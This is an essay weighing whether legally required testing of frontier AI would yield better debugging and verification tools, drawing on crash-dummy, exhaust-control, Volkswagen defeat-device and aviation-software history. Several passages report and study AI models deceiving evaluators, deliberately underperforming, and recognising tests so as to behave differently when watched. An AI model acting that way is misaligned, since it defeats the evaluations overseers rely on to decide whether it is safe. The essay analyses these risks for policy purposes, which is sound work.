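# Would Requiring Rigorous Testing of AI Systems Produce Better Debugging and Verification Tools?

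## The argument that required testing produces better tools

A testing requirement is a law, contract term or industry norm under which a company may sell or use a system only after it passes stated tests. Aircraft, cars and medicines all face such requirements. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and several AI companies have proposed extending them to artificial intelligence, above all to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the debate concerns whether tests would keep dangerous systems off the market. Some supporters also claim that developers who had to pass demanding tests would put money and skilled people into better ways of finding faults in AI systems and showing that the faults are gone. Critics reply that developers would spend as little as they could to pass, or that legislators would require tests nobody knows how to run.

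### Testing, debugging and verification

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Debugging means looking for the cause of a wrong result in order to remove it. Verification means showing that a system has a stated property, whether by tests, measurement or proof.

A tester checking a program that calculates postage from a parcel's weight enters two kilograms and gets the price for three. The tester knows the program is wrong but not why, so an engineer reads the code until she finds a line that counts the packaging twice, and corrects it. If the post office also wants assurance that the program never charges less than the minimum fee, she can try many more parcels or prove it from the code for every weight at once. Trying more parcels soon becomes impractical. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion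 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Formal verification avoids trying every input by proving mathematically, with a machine checking each step, that a system meets a written specification.

This routine breaks down at the debugging stage for a trained neural network, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the difference in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A food delivery app lets a customer add a tip because a programmer wrote that feature, whereas nobody wrote the part of a language model that summarises a financial document. He compared his engineers' work to growing a plant, since they set the conditions but did not design the resulting structure and cannot easily explain it.

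In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalled that for most of the field's history, engineers built AI systems component by component and could usually predict whether a change would help. Modern training instead makes quintillions of small adjustments to the billions or trillions of numbers in a circuit. An engineer can read all of those numbers and still learn almost nothing about why the system gave a particular answer. Part of the reason, Amodei explained, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. The numbers behind a fault are therefore likely to support abilities that the developer wants to keep.

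Methods for fixing models are correspondingly crude. The usual remedy for bad output is more training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they ranked highly. Russell testified that this made racist remarks and advice on bioweapons rarer in ChatGPT but did not eliminate them. The process did not require anyone to find out why the model produced them.

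Developers rely heavily on behavioural tests, which examine only what a system does with given inputs and can be badly misleading. Russell's research group showed that an average human player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by using an unusual but legal style of play that would not have troubled a human opponent. The programs' long record of victories had not revealed this weakness. The problem is worse if a model might be hiding something. Amodei likened asking a model whether it is deceitful to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, because the answer may be informative but nobody should rely on it.

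Interpretability research studies which computations inside a network produce its behaviour, and aims to supply the missing debugging tool. Amodei compares the finished tool to a medical scan. A developer would scan the model, treat any problems the scan revealed, and scan again to check whether the treatment had worked. Existing methods fall well short of that, and the question is whether a legal requirement to test would speed up their development.

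### How a requirement might pay for tools

The argument has four steps. A testing requirement makes passing valuable, because a developer earns nothing from a model it is not allowed to release. Developers therefore pay for tools that help them pass. Their spending improves the tools. Regulators who see the better tools in use can then tighten the requirement, which starts the cycle again.

A blocked release could cost a developer a lot of money. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal from June, uses $500 million in annual AI revenue as one criterion for whether a company is big enough to regulate. A company just over that threshold takes in nearly $10 million a week from AI. If a blocked release put a tenth of that at risk, a ten-week delay would cost about as much as a sizeable research team does in a year. The biggest developers would stand to lose many times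 more.

But the same money could hire people to tune the model until it scored well on the test. The argument is weak here because a developer wants to pass, and building a better tool is only one way to do that. A technology-forcing rule, which sets a standard that existing technology can't meet, is meant to rule out the other ways. If nobody develops the new technology, though, the regulator has to choose between halting the industry and backing down.

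Developers might also respond by changing the product. Russell told the senators that AI systems that defame real people or give guidance on biological weapons should not remain on the market. He also said he saw no obvious way to fix the core problems of large language models short of abandoning them as a route to general-purpose AI. If he is right, a strict rule might produce a different and more predictable kind of AI without much improving the tools for inspecting the present kind.

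### Four versions of the proposal

Supporters disagree about what tests a developer should have to pass. In *AI red lines* (2025), Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council proposed prohibiting certain behaviours. A behavioural red line is an act that an AI system must not perform even at a user's request, such as copying itself autonomously or breaking into a computer. The group wanted each line to be measurable, to mark a severe and widely condemned harm, and to apply everywhere. They also wanted compliance to be hard, well beyond what can be achieved with an output filter, a program that screens a model's answers and blocks the bad ones. This condition matters more for tools, because a developer can add a filter without learning anything about the underlying model. The group wanted the high-confidence guarantees that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power.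 A developer might offer these as a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Formal proof, which the group called the gold standard for software, would be stronger still.

The conditions conflict, though. "No advice on weapons of mass destruction" is clearly hard to guarantee, but the World Economic Forum group conceded that it is also hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. A proof needs a written specification, and this line is too vague to provide one. A ban on breaking into computers is easier to specify, but it is unclear whether anyone could guarantee that a general-purpose agent will never do it. The group acknowledged doubts about both feasibility and enforcement.

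Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, would examine the developer instead of the model. A company would have to show that it understands what sort of model its training produced, and why. These researchers worry that a capable model may try to deceive its evaluators, and that catching such a model could be harder than training one that does not deceive. They consider tests of raw ability more reliable, because a model would struggle to conceal a skill while its trainers were drilling it on that skill, whereas it should find it easy to look well-behaved for an examiner. They would therefore use ability tests to decide how much understanding a company must show, and require more as measured capability rises.

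This version would lead most directly to new tools, since companies could comply only by doing interpretability research or something like it. Its largest weakness is that nobody can yet define the test, which its own proponents treat as the main obstacle. One candidate is causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An experimenter takes the parts of the network that a proposed explanation treats as irrelevant, replaces their activity with activity from other inputs, and checks whether the behaviour survives. An explanation in which every part of the network matters leaves nothing to replace, so it passes perfectly even though it is worthless. Redwood has experimented with ways to narrow this loophole, but a company with a release date to meet would find it quickly.

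*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) starts with record-keeping rather than pass marks. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, for example, while a compulsory nutrition label is process regulation. The paper argues that thin evidence about AI risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the evidence.

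Nine of their 15 proposed goals would require developers to document something, including internal risk assessments, outside risk assessments and monitoring after release. Two more would let regulators read the documents unredacted and let courts compare one developer's file with a rival's. At present a company has a reason not to write down its concerns, because an opposing lawyer may read them to a jury. If every developer had to keep a file and courts could compare them, the developer with the thinnest testing would stand out. The three call this the 7D effect, after the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". In February 2025 they surveyed seven jurisdictions, including the EU, China and the United States, and found none that gave courts this power of comparison.

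Their reply to the complaint about burden weakens the argument that required testing produces better tools. They point out that major developers have already promised the most demanding of these measures, so much of the compliance may be trivial. But a requirement that adds almost no work is unlikely to lead developers to build new tools. It would help later, once regulators had read the files and learned which tests were weak and where a stricter requirement would change what developers do.

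*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) takes the same idea further. Barnett and Thiergart, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, start from how developers now test for danger. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks (manageable stand-ins for the harmful acts), and try to get the model to perform them. The developer holds back the release or adds safeguards if the model succeeds, and infers that the model is safe if it fails.

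That inference holds only if three assumptions do:

- The evaluators thought of every route to harm.
- No model could commit the harmful act without also being able to do the proxy task.
- The evaluators tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions may be defensible when the threat is human misuse, provided that the evaluators include experts and have deeper access to the model than the public gets. They see no present way to justify them for a model that acts on its own. Such a model might cause harm in a way no human had considered, or it might underperform on purpose, which would be easier if it could recognize that it was being tested (evaluation awareness). Predicting what the next model will be able to do takes seven further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does.

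Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish these assumptions and defend them before outside experts, and that development stop where the defence fails. This would give developers a reason to produce the missing science. But by their own account the field lacks that science now, so a strict regulator applying the rule today would have to halt the riskiest projects immediately, and a lenient one would get into the habit of accepting poor justifications.

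### Where the chain could break

The alignment researchers who favour a standard of understanding also warn that a legislature in a hurry will write an existing test into law. For AI, that probably means an outside evaluator questions a finished model without seeing its internals or earlier versions. Once passing that test counts as being safe, developers have little commercial reason to fund anything deeper. A premature mandate could therefore leave the tools worse than they would be with no mandate.

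Fatima Faisal Khan, who annotated a federal framework that OpenAI published in June 2026, doubts that letting the regulator update the test is a simple remedy. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) notes that a US agency cannot rewrite binding requirements at will. It must by law give notice, take comments and explain each change. That slows the agency down, but it also protects the rules from the regulated companies, whose staff will usually be the most technically capable people involved.

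Paper compliance, meaning compliance with a rule's wording that brings none of the intended assurance, is a separate worry, and the best evidence for it comes from a company's experience with its own rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei reported that Anthropic had run into the problem several times under its voluntary safety policy. By his account, unimportant items on a fixed list of requirements tend to end up taking 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while serious risks turn out to be missing from the list. The percentage reads more as a figure of speech than a measurement. Still, Anthropic had these problems even though it wrote the rules itself and could amend them whenever it liked, which no company can do with a statute.

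Khan found another way OpenAI's text would allow paper compliance. The proposed annual audit would check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, but nobody would check whether the framework was good or the redactions in the published version were justified.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford examine proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and object that a rule may require something nobody can build. For example, many proposals rely on watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated text so that software can recognise it later, but experts dispute whether anyone can do this reliably. Mandatory explanations are even harder to achieve. Existing methods struggle with modern systems, specialists disagree about which methods count, and explanation may reduce accuracy. They warn that rules ignoring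 these problems may be only for show, or even do harm.

Technology-forcing rules are meant to demand what nobody can yet build, so the objection counts against them only in a narrower form. A rule can plausibly push engineers toward a target they would recognise on reaching it. Watermarking has such a target, a detector that reliably identifies AI-generated text, and engineers could measure how close they had come. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure either loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. It is much harder to see how a deadline would produce a definition of the target for these risks.

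Guha and colleagues saw no US agency with the position or resources to audit AI systems, and keeping outside auditors independent of the companies they examine is a long-standing problem. Some of the proposals could also favour powerful incumbents. That matters for tools as well as competition, because a rule that reduced the number of developers would leave toolmakers with fewer customers.

### Amodei's two positions

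Amodei has argued both for waiting and for acting, about fourteen months apart. In April 2025 he thought mandating the "AI MRI" made no sense because the practice was too undeveloped to know what a law should require. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability before a release, so that companies could learn from one another and the public could see which were careful. He also counted on competition, writing that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions, and that competitors who disliked the prospect should invest in it themselves. Without any legal requirement to do so, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

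By June 2026 he was calling for binding rules. He argued that legislation written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form they would take. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had since shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He wanted regulation based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

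Anthropic's accompanying framework is more cautious than the aircraft comparison suggests. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and that either exceed the revenue threshold or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of enactment, each would have to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would see the developer's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish any disagreement with the report's conclusions. Anthropic concedes that a mature supply of such evaluators does not exist. It also expects developers to shop around for lenient ones, and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases. The framework gives legislators several options on blocking, with remedies ranging from fines to restrictions on models already in use.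 One option would let the agency act only by going to court.

Amodei's two positions are closer than they look. In 2025 he opposed requiring developers to use a particular instrument. In 2026 he proposed requiring them to obtain a finding about risk, but left the choice of instrument open. His testing proposals do not include interpretability scans. Leaving the choice open avoids writing an immature method into law, but behavioural tests might then be enough to satisfy the requirement. In that case, the mandate would create a market for evaluators and do little for debugging.

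Other proposals that month were weaker. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026) reported that President Trump's executive order only encouraged companies to share models with government auditors a month before release. OpenAI's framework would make a government evaluation compulsory, but Khan observes that the evaluator could not stop a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if the agency had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

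Amodei's proposal drew suspicion on commercial grounds. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the company would be accused of trying to lock in its dominance, and Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that the call sounded like a market leader trying to "freeze the market". Anthropic's thresholds would exempt small companies, which partly answers the charge, but a startup would still face the full cost just as it grew large enough to compete. Khan makes the same point about OpenAI's version, comparing its audits and evaluations to a tollbooth.

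### Five questions for any case

Older industries and existing AI laws offer many cases in which a requirement and a tool appeared close together in time. The timing alone does not show that the requirement produced the tool. Five questions help determine whether it did.

1. Did the rule bind? A company that can miss the standard and keep selling has little reason to pay for anything. This covers the regulator's power to block a sale, and also whether it had the staff and the will to use it.

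2. Could a cheap test satisfy it? If a filter, a form or a narrow benchmark was enough, most of the money will have gone there.

3. Did the science for a better tool exist? Engineers can turn a known principle into a working product under pressure. Where nobody could say what a successful tool would do, a deadline had nothing to act on.

4. Who checked the tool? A developer that builds an instrument in order to pass has an interest in an instrument that says yes. Somebody else has to establish that it detects the faults it claims to detect, preferably by trying it on systems with known faults.

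5. Would the tool have come anyway? Developers want working products for their own reasons, and some want to sell the tools, as Anthropic hoped to do with interpretability before any law required it. The most useful evidence here is the order of events, including whether the tool was already in development when the rule arrived, and what companies outside the rule's reach were doing at the time.

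## Car crash and exhaust rules

American carmakers faced two technology-forcing rules at almost the same time, one on crash protection under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 and one on exhaust in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970. They challenged both in court, and the records of those cases show who built and paid for the testing instruments and how far the rules were responsible for them.

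### The crash test dummy

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the 1966 act, began by requiring seat belts, but few people wore them. *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court's decision on the carmakers' challenge, puts use at 20 to 30 per cent for lap belts and 1 to 5 per cent for lap and shoulder belts together. Belts worked very well when worn properly. In a study of more than 28,000 Swedish accidents, nobody wearing both belts died at speeds below 60 miles per hour.

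NHTSA therefore turned to passive restraints, which protect people who do nothing to protect themselves, and in practice this meant airbags. In July 1969 the agency proposed airbags in all new cars by January 1972. After 24 published notices, the deadline for full passive protection was August 1975. Most of the changes had relaxed the rule or postponed it at the carmakers' request.

The rule described a crash and limited what instruments inside a dummy could record, without mentioning airbags. In a head-on crash into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, the dummy's chest could not decelerate at more than 60 times the acceleration of gravity, except very briefly. The load on each upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds, and a head injury score, which combined the strength and duration of the deceleration, could not exceed 1,000. Carmakers could use any device that met these limits, though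 they all insisted that only an airbag could.

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers sued. They argued first that NHTSA could require only devices ready to install. All three judges rejected this, reasoning that it would bring back the voluntary system the act had replaced. Congress had already turned down an industry request to tie the pace of safety rules to the industry's own innovation. The judges held that NHTSA could set a standard that carmakers would meet only by spending more on safety technology than they otherwise would, and could extend the deadline if the work ran late. But it could not require the impossible or put a company out of business.

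The carmakers won their challenge to the test dummy. The act required every standard to be stated in objective terms, which the majority took to mean that repeating a test under identical conditions must give identical results, measured by instruments rather than judged by people. NHTSA had taken its dummy from a Society of Automotive Engineers recommended practice that left much of the design open. Two dummies could both meet the specification even if one had a stiff neck and the other a floppy one, which changed the forces on the head. Their chests could also differ enough to produce very different decelerations, and the head had a similar problem. A carmaker could therefore pass its own test, fail the government's, and face penalties because the two had bought different dummies.

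The engineers who wrote the specification had not meant it for this use. Their subcommittee's minutes from May 1971 describe it as a general guide to a research tool, unsuitable as a rigid set of requirements. NHTSA claimed only that the specification was the most complete one available, not that it was fully objective. The agency promised a better version. Until then, it offered to disregard a failed government test if it concluded that differences between dummies had caused the failure. The majority called this assurance illusory because it left the decision to the agency's judgment.

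The court held that NHTSA could make carmakers invent the airbag, but that they could not "simultaneously be required to develop a testing device". It struck out the test dummy specification and postponed the passive restraint deadline until a reasonable time after NHTSA had specified a better dummy.

Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought the act required the injury limits to be objective, which they were because anyone could measure them, but did not require a finished dummy when the agency issued the rule. In his view, NHTSA only had to settle the dummy's specification a reasonable time before the deadline. He thought that test methods improve only as advancing technology creates a need for them, so waiting for a perfect dummy would delay both the tests and the technology being tested. He saw no reason the industry should not help develop the two together. He predicted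 that the ruling would postpone the airbag indefinitely.

He was nearly right about the airbag. A later appeals decision, *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, describes how the passive restraint rule failed in Congress as well as in the courts. In the interim, carmakers could comply by installing an interlock that kept the engine from starting until front-seat occupants fastened their belts. Motorists hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it and gave itself a veto over passive restraint rules. General Motors had said in 1970 that all its 1975 cars would have passive protection as standard equipment. After the deadline was dropped, it sold about 10,000 cars with airbags and then stopped. Federal law did not require front airbags in every new car until September 1997.

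NHTSA had published the replacement dummy, known as Hybrid II, by 1 August 1973, less than a year after the court's December 1972 ruling. *49 C.F.R. Part 572* defines it by about 250 drawings and specifications. Designing it from scratch would have taken longer, but NHTSA could draw on earlier work. General Motors, which was not among the companies that sued, had already sent NHTSA proposed changes to the old specification during the rulemaking. Mary Bellis, who writes popular histories of inventions, says that General Motors then prepared drawings and calibration tests and gave them to the dummy manufacturers and the government in 1972.

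So the rule came before the better dummy, but the ruling mostly sped up work already under way. Bellis describes the drawings and tests as General Motors' own work, which suggests that the company paid for them. A carmaker had strong reasons to help, since it would have to pay the penalties if a badly specified dummy caused a sound car to fail. The science was also not especially hard, because engineers already knew how to build a dummy and needed only to agree on one.

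### From a repeatable dummy to a realistic one

A dummy can give the same reading every time and still be a poor model of a person. The carmakers had also raised this problem, but the majority did not rule on it because the lack of repeatability was enough to decide the case. Hybrid II solved the repeatability problem the court had identified but did not address how well a dummy represents a person.

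Work on making crash dummies more realistic had a different source of funding. According to Humanetics, a company that makes dummies, NHTSA hired General Motors in 1973 to develop an improved dummy, which became the ATD 502, and carmakers paid through their trade association for a separate design from the Highway Safety Research Institute. The engineering paper *Hybrid III-A Biomechanically-Based Crash Test Dummy* (1977) introduced General Motors' successor to the government-funded dummy. The new dummy kept the ATD 502's head design and seating posture but had a new neck, chest and knees based on data about how human bodies respond to impact. It also had sensors for neck load and for chest deflection, the distance an impact pushes the ribs inward.

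Hybrid III's chest sensor detected what the older Hybrid II had missed, because Hybrid II gauged chest injury only by acceleration. A belt concentrates force on a narrow strip of the body while an airbag spreads it, so two restraints could slow the chest at the same rate and do very different damage to the ribs. General Motors engineers told the Los Angeles Times, in *High-Tech Rival to U.S. Model*, that tests on animals and cadavers, including studies of crushed chests, had let them measure chest injury more accurately. Hybrid III could record 41 channels of data, compared with Hybrid II's eight.

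No rule required any of this, and for some years the existing rule hindered it. The regulation specified Hybrid II down to the drawings, so carmakers could not use the better dummy to show compliance. In December 1983, General Motors petitioned to use Hybrid III, and NHTSA accepted it as an alternative in July 1986. Carmakers could then choose either dummy until September 1997, when NHTSA made Hybrid III the only one for this standard, 20 years after its design was published. General Motors caused part of the delay by waiting six years to petition. The rest came from writing the dummy into law in enough detail to satisfy the court.

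The current regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules, still identifies the Hybrid III dummy by a General Motors drawing package. Regulators are also still working to make separate copies of the dummy behave alike. In January 2025, NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5TH Percentile Female Test Dummy* revised the chest jacket of the small female version, partly to limit variation between jackets from different manufacturers.

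### The 1970 exhaust limits

Buyers demanded cleaner exhaust even less than safer cars, because the driver pays for it and other people benefit. Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, argued in 1970 that individual buyers would not spend more on cleaner cars and that regulation had to shape the market. Johnson, in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, describes him as speaking for the industry in favour of that year's law. The companies' record supports his point about the market. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting it.

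A mild exhaust limit had already failed to bring new equipment into cars. In 1964 California approved four exhaust devices from independent firms, most of them using catalysts, and the approval triggered a requirement that 1966 models meet the limit. The carmakers met it by adjusting their engines instead of using the devices, which left the firms that had developed them with almost no customers.

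In 1970 Congress set exhaust limits too strict for carmakers to meet by adjusting their existing engines. They had to cut carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons by 90 per cent on 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent on 1976 models. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a workable test from the start. A technician drives the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed sequence of speeds modelled on a Los Angeles commute, while analysers measure the exhaust. A company cannot sell a model in the United States until the EPA certifies it, so this rule gave the government more control over carmakers than the crash standard, under which carmakers certify their own cars and the government checks some of them later.

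The law let the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, suspend the 1975 limits for one year if the technology was not available. The carmakers applied for a suspension in 1972 and he refused. They appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which decided *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* in 1973. Ruckelshaus had adjusted the companies' own test data using engineering assumptions and predicted that cars would meet the limits. The National Academy of Sciences, which had studied the matter at Congress's request, had concluded that the technology was not yet available. The judges held that an agency that disagrees with such a finding must explain why its method of prediction is reliable. They also compared the harm from the two possible mistakes. Wrongly granting a suspension meant an extra year of dirtier new cars, while wrongly refusing one could stop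 production at a large part of the industry.

The court also saw that a rule of this kind can put a company that works hard to comply at a disadvantage. Ford seemed to be ahead on emissions. If its rivals failed to meet the standard in 1975, the government would probably relax it rather than close them down, and Ford would have spent heavily on equipment that its competitors had avoided buying. A company that expects the regulator to back down therefore has good reason to let others invest first.

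The court sent the decision back to the EPA without ordering a suspension itself. In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the extra year, but he set interim limits strict enough, especially in California, to keep pressing carmakers to cut emissions. Most 1975 American cars had catalytic converters, in which a thin coating of platinum and palladium helps carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in the exhaust react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Honda met the standard without a converter, using an engine that burned a lean mixture more completely. The law allowed this because it limited emissions without requiring a particular device.

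The engineer Eugene Houdry had worked on catalytic converters for car exhaust in the 1950s, but lead in petrol coated the catalyst and ruined it. The rule turned the converter into a mass product, with a good deal of help from outside the car industry. The EPA ordered filling stations to stock unleaded fuel, Corning supplied a ceramic honeycomb that exposed a large surface to the gas, and chemical companies such as Engelhard supplied the coating.

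After the first delay, Congress and the EPA repeatedly put off the final limits. New cars did not meet the hydrocarbon limit until 1980 or the carbon monoxide limit until 1981, and the original limit on nitrogen oxides did not apply to them until the mid-1990s. The law missed its deadlines, but by the early 1980s it had cut two of the three pollutants by as much as Congress had asked.

Jaegul Lee, Francisco Veloso and their co-authors have done the most systematic work on whether the exhaust limits caused the inventions. *Forcing technological change* (2010) examines how carmakers and suppliers organise research under a technology-forcing rule, when nobody knows which solution will work. In a follow-up, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (2011), Lee, Veloso and Hounshell analysed patents for car emission control technology alongside regulatory actions from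 1970 to 1998. They found that both carmakers and component suppliers innovated under the technology-forcing standards and brought more advanced controls into use.

Patents are an imperfect measure because companies sometimes file them to block rivals, and a count of inventions does not measure how clean the cars were. It is also hard to know what carmakers would have done without the federal limits, since every company selling cars in the United States faced the same ones. But the patent findings agree with the other evidence. Buyers were not asking for converters, and the companies had declined to fit them in the 1960s but fitted them by the million once the law gave them little choice. The suppliers' role also weakens the idea that a rule works mainly by redirecting a regulated company's own research budget, because some of the most important work came from firms that the rule did not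 regulate but that saw a market in it.

### Diagnostics written into law

Catalytic converters made cars cleaner, but they did not help anyone find out why a particular car was polluting. A car that passed its certification test when new could pollute heavily a few years later because of a worn sensor, and the driver might not notice.

The limits on nitrogen oxides indirectly gave carmakers a way to find such faults. A converter that removes all three pollutants at once works only if the engine keeps the ratio of air to fuel within a narrow range, so carmakers put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer in control of the fuel. According to a history published by Equitable Growth (2016), a begrudging effort to reduce emissions turned the automobile into "a computer with an engine and wheels". A computer that reads the engine's sensors many times a second can also check whether their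 readings make sense, and by the early 1980s General Motors was selling cars that stored fault codes for mechanics.

California then made this kind of self-checking compulsory. From the 1988 model year, its air regulator required on-board diagnostics that monitored certain emission-related parts and lit a warning lamp when one failed. In this first version, each manufacturer used its own connectors and codes. In 1990 Congress told the EPA to require diagnostic systems, and by the 1996 model year all new cars nationally had the second version, OBD-II. It covered far more parts and required every manufacturer to use the same plug and codes, so an independent garage could read any car with one inexpensive scanner.

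OBD-II is a debugging tool in a fairly strict sense, because it points to the cause of a fault. To check the catalytic converter, for example, the computer compares oxygen sensors in front of it and behind it. The front reading swings up and down as the engine adjusts its fuel. A healthy converter stores and releases oxygen, so the rear reading stays fairly steady. If the rear reading begins to swing with the front one, the converter is failing, and the computer records a code for that fault. The computer can also identify which cylinder is misfiring, because each cylinder gives the crankshaft a small push when it fires, and a misfire leaves that push out.

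At least one carmaker was already using the basic idea before the rules required it, and engines with computers would probably have acquired better self-tests anyway. But carmakers had little reason to provide a common plug and publish the codes, which let rival garages compete with their own dealers. The exhaust limits had also been in force for more than a decade without producing such a broad diagnostic system. Regulators got one by requiring it directly, when cars already had the computers needed to run it.

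### Volkswagen and the test on the road

The certification test for exhaust was repeatable, as the judges in the crash case had wanted. A car on rollers follows the same speeds, second by second, in every laboratory, so two tests of one car should agree closely. But anything that can read the car's speed can recognise the test from that sequence.

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with a defeat device, meaning something that weakens emission controls outside the test. The device was software in the engine's computer. According to the agency, it used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. On the test rollers, the wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves, which seldom happens on a road. When the readings matched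 a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software. An AI model with evaluation awareness could also behave differently in tests than in use, without anyone having programmed it to.

The laboratory test could not have exposed this, however carefully technicians ran it. A small, inexpensive project by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, led to the discovery. The organisation expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe, so it hired a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. The team put a portable analyser in the back of each car, connected it to the tailpipe and drove. In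 results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was generally within it. California's regulator investigated, and Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical explanations and a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted to the software only after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels, which it could not sell without certification.

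Portable instruments came out of an earlier case of cheating. In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled charges that their software saved fuel on long motorway drives by letting nitrogen oxide emissions rise, which the laboratory test did not catch. The settlements required the companies to measure the emissions of trucks in use, but existing portable equipment was not good enough. The West Virginia group used the companies' money to build a better system, and so had the right skills 15 years later.

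Probably nobody else would have paid for this work. A carmaker that wants a certificate needs a good copy of the official test, and has no commercial use for an instrument whose results could contradict it. Regulators also had little reason to want one as long as they believed the laboratory results. People used the first generation of instruments on the assumption that cars would behave the same outside the laboratory. They needed a second generation once somebody found or suspected that this assumption was wrong.

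Europe was developing an on-road emissions test before the Volkswagen scandal. The European Commission's research centre had found that diesels exceeded emissions limits on the road, and the Commission set up a group in 2011 to design the test. EU governments approved the first part in May 2015, four months before the scandal, and settled the limits a month after it. The scandal made the test much harder to resist. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass on public roads with a portable analyser on board, on a trip that mixes city, country and motorway driving. Traffic, weather and hills make every trip different, so software cannot detect the test by matching a fixed driving sequence.

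That variety makes road tests less precise. Two trips in the same car will not give the same number, and portable analysers are less exact than laboratory ones. For this reason, and because the industry asked for more time, the EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later reduced this to about 1.5 times. A carmaker in the position of the 1972 plaintiffs could fairly have complained that its results might not match the government's. The EU kept the laboratory test to get comparable numbers, and added the road test to make it harder for cars to achieve those numbers only in the laboratory.

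The portable analyser still could not show why the Jetta's emissions were high. Independent programmers, among them Felix Domke in Germany, later extracted the code from the engine computers and found that it compared the distance a car had travelled over time with the profiles of official tests. The compulsory diagnostics had not exposed the scheme because they check for failed parts, and these parts were working as programmed. American rules already required carmakers to declare any software that reduced the effect of emission controls. Volkswagen had left this software out of its applications, and the EPA had certified the cars based on what the company submitted.

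## Software and neural networks in aircraft

The EPA certified Volkswagen's diesels without examining the code in their engine computers. An aircraft maker, however, has to show its regulator how engineers specified, wrote and tested the software before the aircraft can carry passengers. This requirement dates from the early 1980s, so we can now see which tools developed around it and who paid for them.

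### What regulators require of flight software

Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate this by testing. Engineers also can't estimate a failure rate from wear, as they might for a pump, because software doesn't wear out. Regulators therefore judge the process that produced the software.

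RTCA, an American standards body whose committees include aircraft companies and regulators, set out such a process in DO-178B in 1992 and revised it as DO-178C in December 2011. The FAA recognises DO-178C in *AC 20-115D*, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in *AMC 20-115D*. In an earlier circular on DO-178C, the FAA said that its guidance "is not mandatory and is not a regulation". The law requires the aircraft to be safe, and a company may use another method to show that its software is safe. It would then have to persuade the regulator that its method was as good, so companies nearly always follow the standard.

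How much work DO-178C requires for a piece of aircraft software depends on the worst effect a failure could have. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft assigns each piece of software a level based on that effect, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). The standard sets 71 objectives for Level A, 26 for Level D and none for Level E. For many of the Level A objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

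### Testing every condition

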